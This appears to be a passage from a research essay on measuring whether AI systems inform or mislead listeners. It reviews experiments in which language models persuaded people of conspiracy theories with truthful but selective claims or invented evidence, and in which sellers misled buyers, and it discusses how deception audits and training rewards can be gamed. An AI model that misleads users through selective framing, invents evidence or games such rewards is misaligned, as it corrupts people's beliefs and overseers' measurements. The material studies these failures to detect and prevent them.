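In Study 3, GPT-4o argued for the theories with claims that were almost as accurate as those it had used against them in Study 2 (average scores of 85.6 and 87.0). Yet the claims for the theories moved people towards beliefs that were mostly false, and the claims against them moved people away. Costello and colleagues distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion the claims together support, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

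An advocate of the chemtrails theory could truthfully say, for instance, that governments have seeded clouds to make rain and have run secret experiments on their own citizens. Neither fact is good evidence that aircraft trails control behaviour, but a listener who hears both without the ordinary explanation of the trails may take them as such evidence. The advocate could also mislead without leaving facts out. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, found that 12 models given a fixed set of true facts and an institution's goal seldom omitted facts to serve that goal, but often put favourable ones earlier or worded them more favourably.

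False claims were not essential to raising belief in conspiracies, even when the model was free to make them. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, close to the averages for all such conversations. Study 4, with 1,272 participants, also suggests this. It used four of the most advanced models then available and again allowed them to invent evidence.

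| Model told to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that mostly followed instructions to promote the theory, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief in it the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but ranking them by their number of false claims would have given the wrong order of influence. GPT-5.2 also made few false claims, but that was because it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to promote it.

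These results count against any standard that looks only at whether each claim is true. The accuracy view does better if it applies to the listener's belief, because the truthful case for a false theory then fails the standard and the case against it passes. Truthful advocacy can also fail under the sender's-belief view, but only if the model itself believes the theory is false. Costello and colleagues didn't ask the models neutrally what they believed. Nor did they measure whether the changes in belief led participants to make worse decisions, which would be needed to apply the interests view. In Study 4, however, arguments against the theories affected what people said they would post on social media much more than arguments in favour did.

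On the information view, the random assignment matters most, because participants' beliefs depended on which side the researchers had told the model to take, regardless of whether the theory was true. The two groups' average changes differed by 24.8 points in Study 2 and 15.5 points in Study 3, so the instruction to be accurate reduced the assignment's influence by a little over a third.

That reasoning also applies to the models that argued against the theories. They moved people towards the truth, but would have argued the opposite case if the researchers had asked. Requiring a goal term of zero would therefore rule out the helpful conversations along with the harmful ones. It is fairer here to compare the models with a sender who wants the listener to decide well. If a model with that aim would usually have argued against the theory anyway, the instruction to do so changed little. GPT-5.2's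 behaviour suggests this may often be so, but the experiments had no group that talked to a model that had not been told to take a side.

### Language models as listeners

AI systems increasingly read and summarise news for people, so true but selected information can mislead these systems too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models collections of social media posts about six news events. The posts were consistent with the factual record, and none established the rumour being tested. Each model reported what it concluded from the posts before seeing the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours.

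The mistakes usually came from a connection that the model added. In posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the police officer Ahmed Merabet appeared early in the account, and later posts reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. In posts about the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney, a model took a count of 13 people to be the number of hostages.

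Checks by other models helped little. When five copies of a model read the same posts and voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model, which reviewed the posts and all five reports, accepted 58% to 70%. This is expected when listeners share a source, because their agreement adds no evidence beyond the posts they all read.

Most of the 14 models were small or already old when the study appeared, so newer ones may do better. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so some of the conclusions may have been true. The models misjudged whether the posts supported those conclusions. The results therefore bear more directly on the information view than on the accuracy view, since a belief that happens to be true still isn't informed if the evidence gave no grounds for it.

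Hu and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the models' responses that would show when true posts were misleading them. They measured how far each post, on its own, raised or lowered a model's belief in a claim, and how widely these effects varied within a collection. They built artificial worlds in which they had set all the facts, so they knew for certain which claims the posts supported. The effects of posts that established a claim varied about as much as those of misleading posts, and in some models more. A cutoff based on short, plain fragments would have flagged 81% to 100% of the well-supported collections as misleading.

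The three models tested on these well-supported claims correctly accepted 96% to 100% of them. So a model can respond to good evidence much as it does to a misleading selection, as with the two vacuum-cleaner customers. To tell the cases apart, someone has to examine how the evidence bears on the claim.

### Experiments in which the facts vary

None of these researchers calculated I(W;B), which requires cases in which the facts differ. In Rogers and colleagues' negotiation, the buyer always planned commercial development. A buyer who planned housing could have given the same answer about past projects, and the answer would then have given sellers no information about the plan. The disclosure games varied the facts, but the researchers used them to study how suspicious listeners were and which messages they followed.

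In Costello and colleagues' first three studies, about 2% of the conspiracy theories that the fact-checker rated as clearly true or clearly false were true. Truth therefore varied very little, and the entropy of W was only 0.15 bits. A model that argued against all of these theories would push people towards the truth 98% of the time, so it would do well on the accuracy view, but it would convey no information about which theories were true. Researchers would need to include many more true conspiracy theories to distinguish a model that follows the evidence from one that always says "false".

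Hu and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment with 158 rumours and 80 true claims, for which they prepared posts in the same way. They had a language model rate how strongly each collection of posts promoted its claim. The ratings ranked a true claim above a rumour about half the time, roughly as often as chance would. Checking whether any single post directly established the claim worked better, finding such a post for 39% of the true claims and 6% of the rumours.

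When Hu and colleagues warned four models about collections that promoted a claim without any such post, the models' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Part of this gain may have come from the option to answer "uncertain", which the models had only with the warnings. That answer counted as correct for a rumour and incorrect for a true claim. With the warnings, the most accurate model reached 76.8%. A model that rejected every claim would have scored 66%, because about two-thirds of the claims were rumours, but its answers would have carried no information about which claims were true.

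## Measuring informing and training AI systems for it

To find out whether an AI system informs its users, an investigator needs to measure how much the users' beliefs depend on the facts, I(W;B), and how much they depend on the system's goals given the facts, I(G;B | W). Both measurements depend on choices the investigator makes before the first conversation.

The investigator must choose which facts count as W. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade other language models to view a house. They tracked five features, such as whether the house had a garage, and excluded features that buyers might infer from one another. They point out that a seller could truthfully say a house has many bathrooms, leading a buyer to assume it also has many bedrooms. If the investigator asked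 only about bathrooms, the buyer would seem better informed. W should therefore include every fact the listener's decision depends on, and the investigator should settle the list before seeing what the system says.

The result also depends on how often each fact holds. If 99 vacuum cleaners in 100 are good, even an adviser who is always right conveys only 0.08 bits, because customers have little left to learn. The investigator can test the system on equal numbers of good and bad machines, then recalculate the average using the proportions that real customers face. Customers' estimates of those proportions may be badly wrong, but they affect the result only through B.

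Averaging over different situations can hide poor results in one of them. Abdulhai and colleagues scored how far listeners' beliefs were from the facts on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.13 when giving nutrition advice and 0.49 when selling a house. The same model without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) scored 0.44 and 0.37. The tuned version has the better average, but it left listeners with less accurate beliefs when selling a house, where it had more to gain from misleading them.

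Finally, the investigator has to find out what listeners believe. People can state a probability, and paying them by a proper scoring rule encourages them to state it carefully. Asking them before the conversation may put them on guard, so it is safer to get the starting beliefs from a separate group. Simulated listeners are cheaper. In the house-selling study, a language model estimated the buyer's beliefs from the dialogue. Such results apply to people only if people are about as trusting as the simulated listener, which the investigator should check on a sample of people.

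### Varying the facts and the instructions

One conversation can't reveal mutual information, because it doesn't show what the system would have said if the facts had been different. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) also proves that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, N samples can't establish with confidence that mutual information exceeds roughly the logarithm of N, which is zero for a single conversation. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information. Establishing 20 bits could take about a million (2²⁰) conversations. An investigator who sets 20 yes-or-no facts by separate coin tosses can avoid needing so many by measuring the information about each fact and adding up the results.

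In one possible test, the investigator writes repair records for fictional machines, tossing one coin to decide whether each machine is good and another to decide whether the system's instructions offer it a commission. Each conversation has a new listener, who doesn't know how either coin landed and afterwards estimates how likely the machine is to be good. Suppose that 400 conversations, 100 for each combination of tosses, produce these invented results.

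| Machine | Listeners who think it is probably good, no commission | Listeners who think it is probably good, commission |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 90% |
| Bad | 10% | 60% |

The listeners' beliefs carry 0.25 bits about the machine overall, with 0.53 bits when there is no commission and 0.09 bits when there is one. The goal term averages 0.11 bits. It is zero for good machines and 0.21 bits for bad ones, so the commission has its effect when the machine is bad.

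This calculation sorts beliefs into only two groups, above and below 50%. Using more groups would preserve more detail but also make some noise look like information. With ten groups and 400 conversations, beliefs that had nothing to do with the machine would still appear to carry about 0.016 bits of information. The investigator can estimate this error by shuffling the facts among the conversations and repeating the calculation.

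Training may have taught a system to favour its maker's products whatever its instructions say. This problem is harder because the test would miss it, just as it would miss a commission that an adviser earns on every machine. To find this influence, the investigator would need to compare versions of the system trained with and without the incentive.

### Messages that nobody uses

Research on groups of learning agents has shown that a message can carry information without informing the agent that receives it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where the messages change what another agent does. They trained pairs of agents to exchange messages before choosing moves in simple games. The messages carried information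 about the sender's next move, so the agents seemed to have learned to communicate.

But when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the senders' original messages were still nearly as informative about their moves (0.198 in the smallest game, compared with 0.202 normally). An agent's messages and moves came from the same layers of its neural network, which was enough to make them related. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. In 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, changing the message made practically no difference to the listener's move.

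On the information view, the messages carried information about the world, since I(W;M) was positive, but they added almost nothing to what the listeners knew. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message directly and recording how the listener responds, much as an experimenter can withhold or randomise an adviser's messages.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues measure the effect on the listener with what they call *belief misalignment*:

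(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of messages the sender sent

The distance is the sum of the listener's errors over the features. In one example, a buyer starts out wrongly expecting a garage and a basement, and honest answers correct both errors. The distance falls from 2 to 0 over three steps, so the score is −2/3. In another example, a support agent never makes a clearly false claim about a laptop but answers a question about a touchscreen by praising the laptop's "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up wrong about the touchscreen, the weight and the battery life. A count of deceptive statements gives the agent a score of zero, but belief misalignment is high.

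To check the measure against human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with these ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of falsehoods and 0.74 for a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved, whether towards the truth or away from it. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 may well be chance, so the evidence for measuring beliefs is stronger than the evidence for using belief misalignment in particular.

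The published scores are also easy to misread because they run from 0 to 1, while the raw scores for house selling generally run from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled the raw scores linearly, a conversation that changed nothing would score 0.67, and a model that scored 0.49 would on average have moved buyers closer to the truth. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misleads people.

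Telling a model to be honest had inconsistent effects on belief misalignment. In the house-selling task, the instruction increased it in five of the eight models and reduced it in two. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 with no special instruction, 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. At least in these models, an instruction is evidently a poor proxy for a goal, so anyone estimating a goal term should check that the instructions change what the system tries to do.

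Training worked better. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to sell houses with a penalty for belief misalignment, and its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model. Its success rate at the task fell by a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though they don't consider this a significant sacrifice. Some loss is expected, because an honest seller can't attract buyers who would come only under a false impression. Training on a filtered set of dialogues achieved nearly two-thirds of the reduction in misalignment with almost no loss of success (a score of 0.25 and a success rate of 0.52).

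Belief misalignment is a version of the accuracy view, so an honest mistake counts the same as a lie. It also can't show how much the listener's beliefs depend on the facts, because the researchers kept the house's features fixed while they varied the seller's instructions. A seller that described every house the same way would score well if the description happened to fit this one.

### Auditing the text

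Another approach is to examine what the system says, which doesn't require a listener. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's response with the facts in its prompt. One language model splits the prompt into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 to 3, based on how much the response's conclusion depends on it. A second model scores the response's treatment of each fact from 0 to 1 for four kinds of manipulation: omitting it, distorting it, changing the subject and obscuring it with vague language. The deception index averages the four scores for each fact and then takes the weighted average over the facts.

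Suppose an adviser knows that a machine's motor often fails (weight 3), that the machine is quiet (2) and that it is blue (1). Asked about the motor, the adviser says only that the machine is quiet and blue. If the motor scores 1 for omission and 1 for changing the subject, the average of its four scores is 0.5, and the index is 3 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.25. A lie about the motor that scored 1 for distortion and 0 for everything else would have an index of only 0.125. It seems wrong for the lie to have the lower index, but averaging the four scores detected deception better than taking the highest one in all 15 models that Cai and colleagues tried.

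On 600 responses that two experts had labelled, the method ranked a deceptive response above an honest one 93.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Asking the same model, GPT-4o, whether a response was deceptive achieved 89.9%. The method achieved 91.0% without the weights, and 89.1% without the division into single facts as well, so both steps seem to help. On 47 longer dialogues, the full method achieved only 65.4%, though asking the model directly did worse than chance.

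DECOR needs a record of what the system knew, and it doesn't show whether anyone believed the response. It also doesn't show whether the adviser left out the motor to make a sale or to save time. An investigator could find out the reason by running the audit on pairs of responses to the same facts, one where the adviser would earn a commission and one where it wouldn't.

### Rewarding information

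A company could also use such measures as a reward in training. Path-specific objectives remove any incentive to change beliefs, whereas this reward would encourage changes that match the facts. Rewarding the system for each bit of information the listener receives would favor trivial messages over useful ones. For example, a machine's random ten-digit serial number carries about 33 bits, while whether the machine is reliable carries at most one.

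In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) used mutual information in training to encourage agents to start communicating. They rewarded senders for messages that depended on the sender's experience, and listeners for responding to messages. This helped, but they warned that most behaviour that scores well on these rewards is bad for the task, since much of what an agent could report is of no use to its partner. They therefore added these rewards to the ordinary reward for completing the task.

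Rewarding true claims has a similar flaw. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward that depends mainly on how many of a response's claims are supported by evidence, with little weight on relevance. True claims that didn't address the question appeared in about two-fifths of the long responses, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. *Core* (2024) describes how a biography can improve its factual score by stating that its subject exists or breathes, and proposes weighting claims by how informative they are. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) rewards a speaker when the listener understands what it means and penalizes the speaker for each word. The penalty discourages padding, but neither method excludes a serial number, which is short and highly informative. The trainer has to specify W to exclude it.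 If W is whether the machine is reliable, reciting the serial number earns no reward.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, specify W with a question whose answer is known. They turn the question into a request for a paragraph, which the model writes. A reader then uses the paragraph to forecast the answer, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. Their model learned to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". Readers made better calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of models trained for factuality, with similar accuracy.

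This reward fits the information view well because the average gain in log score equals the mutual information minus the reader's loss from misreading the messages. It therefore rewards the model for information only to the extent that the reader can use it.

The choice of scoring rule affects whether a system does best by conveying its actual confidence. Suppose a system is 70% sure that a machine is good. Under the log score, it does best by leaving the reader at 70%. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a reward that rises linearly with the listener's probability for the right answer once this exceeds 50%. The expected reward from that term is 0.14 if the listener ends up at 70% and 0.35 if the listener becomes certain that the machine is good, so the system gains by overstating its case. Belief misalignment would have the same weakness if it used listeners'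 probabilities, because it also measures error as a simple distance.

All these accuracy rewards require someone who knows the answer. If the answer key is wrong, the system gets a higher reward for repeating the error, and its listeners learn the error instead of the truth. Some answers become available later, such as whether a machine broke down within a year. But nobody can yet supply an answer key for many of the questions on which people would most value an AI system's advice.

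Whoever chooses the questions can also game the reward. A manufacturer could train its adviser on questions about suction, noise and the warranty, and never ask about breakdowns. The adviser would learn to answer those questions accurately, but training would not reward it for mentioning that the motor fails. A system that can influence what its users ask could similarly steer them towards questions it answers well. The questions should therefore come from the decisions listeners face, and someone with no stake in those decisions should select them. The reward should also depend on what listeners believe, since the model that Costello and colleagues told to be accurate still raised belief in mostly false theories.

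A trainer could discourage the influence of the system's goal more directly by running each conversation twice, with the same facts but different assigned goals, and penalising any difference in what the listener ends up believing.

### When the listener's goals can change

The cases so far involve a fact for the listener to learn, but Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers influence on what people want. Byrnes doubts that any principled line separates good counsel from manipulation when a person's goals can change. If Bob deceives you about what a button does and you press it, people tend to say that the press came from Bob's free will, not yours. Byrnes argues that this treats free will as uncaused, although every desire has causes. The better an AI system can predict how those causes work, the less sense the distinction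 between counsel and manipulation will make to it. Byrnes also suspects that people often say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

Byrnes considers a proposal, similar to a goal term of zero, in which the AI system would provide relevant information without caring what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes rejects it because a system can't explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want.

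The information criterion can't settle this dispute, because it requires a W. Suppose an AI system tells someone true stories about how pigs suffer on farms, and the person comes to care much more about pigs. The stories may inform the person about farms. But to say whether the new concern is informed, we would need a fact about how much people should care, and there may not be one. A moral realist would say that there is, but investigators can't vary that fact at random.

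Letting W be what the person will want in a year doesn't help, because the system can influence that. Suppose a system picks half of its users at random, tells them they will come to love jazz, and then makes sure they do. If the other users never come to love it and don't expect to, everyone's beliefs are accurate and carry a full bit about W, even though the system made its own prediction come true. W could instead be what the person would want after ideal reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result and doesn't know how to train a system to aim for it.

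The most convincing reply comes from Max Harms, whose own proposal Byrnes had criticised. Harms points out that facts usually change people's plans but not their goals. Driving home one evening, Harms learned that an accident had closed the road and took a detour, but still wanted to get home. Byrnes then conceded that the original post may have overstated how easily facts change what people want, though he still doesn't know how to build the distinction into the kind of AI he studies. Most advice about products, illnesses or engineering also changes plans and not goals, so the information criterion can be useful for such advice even if it doesn't address how people should choose their ultimate goals.

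Another commenter answers the point about explanation by suggesting that an AI system should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but not to reach a particular conclusion. The system would try to increase I(W;B), where W is the content of the evidence, while the goal term for the conclusion stayed at zero. This would let the system aim to be understood.

Neither reply covers a system that uses true facts to change someone's ultimate goals, which Harms also worries about. The goal term can still detect this, because it doesn't require a right answer. An investigator could keep the facts about pigs fixed, vary whether the system aims to make people care about pigs, and see whether people's concern differs. But a friend who hopes to make someone kinder, and succeeds, would produce the same result, so the measure can't show whether the influence was bad.

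Another comment on Byrnes's post proposes leaving that judgement to the person, using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. Under this principle, if you knew you would later give a claim probability r, you should give it r now. People can reasonably follow it for opinions they will form by studying a question, but not for those they will form when drunk. Similarly, many people don't want to try heroin even though they know it would make them want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. The commenter admits that this names the distinction without explaining what makes a change legitimate. The proposal also relies on people's foresight, and another commenter notes that some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them.
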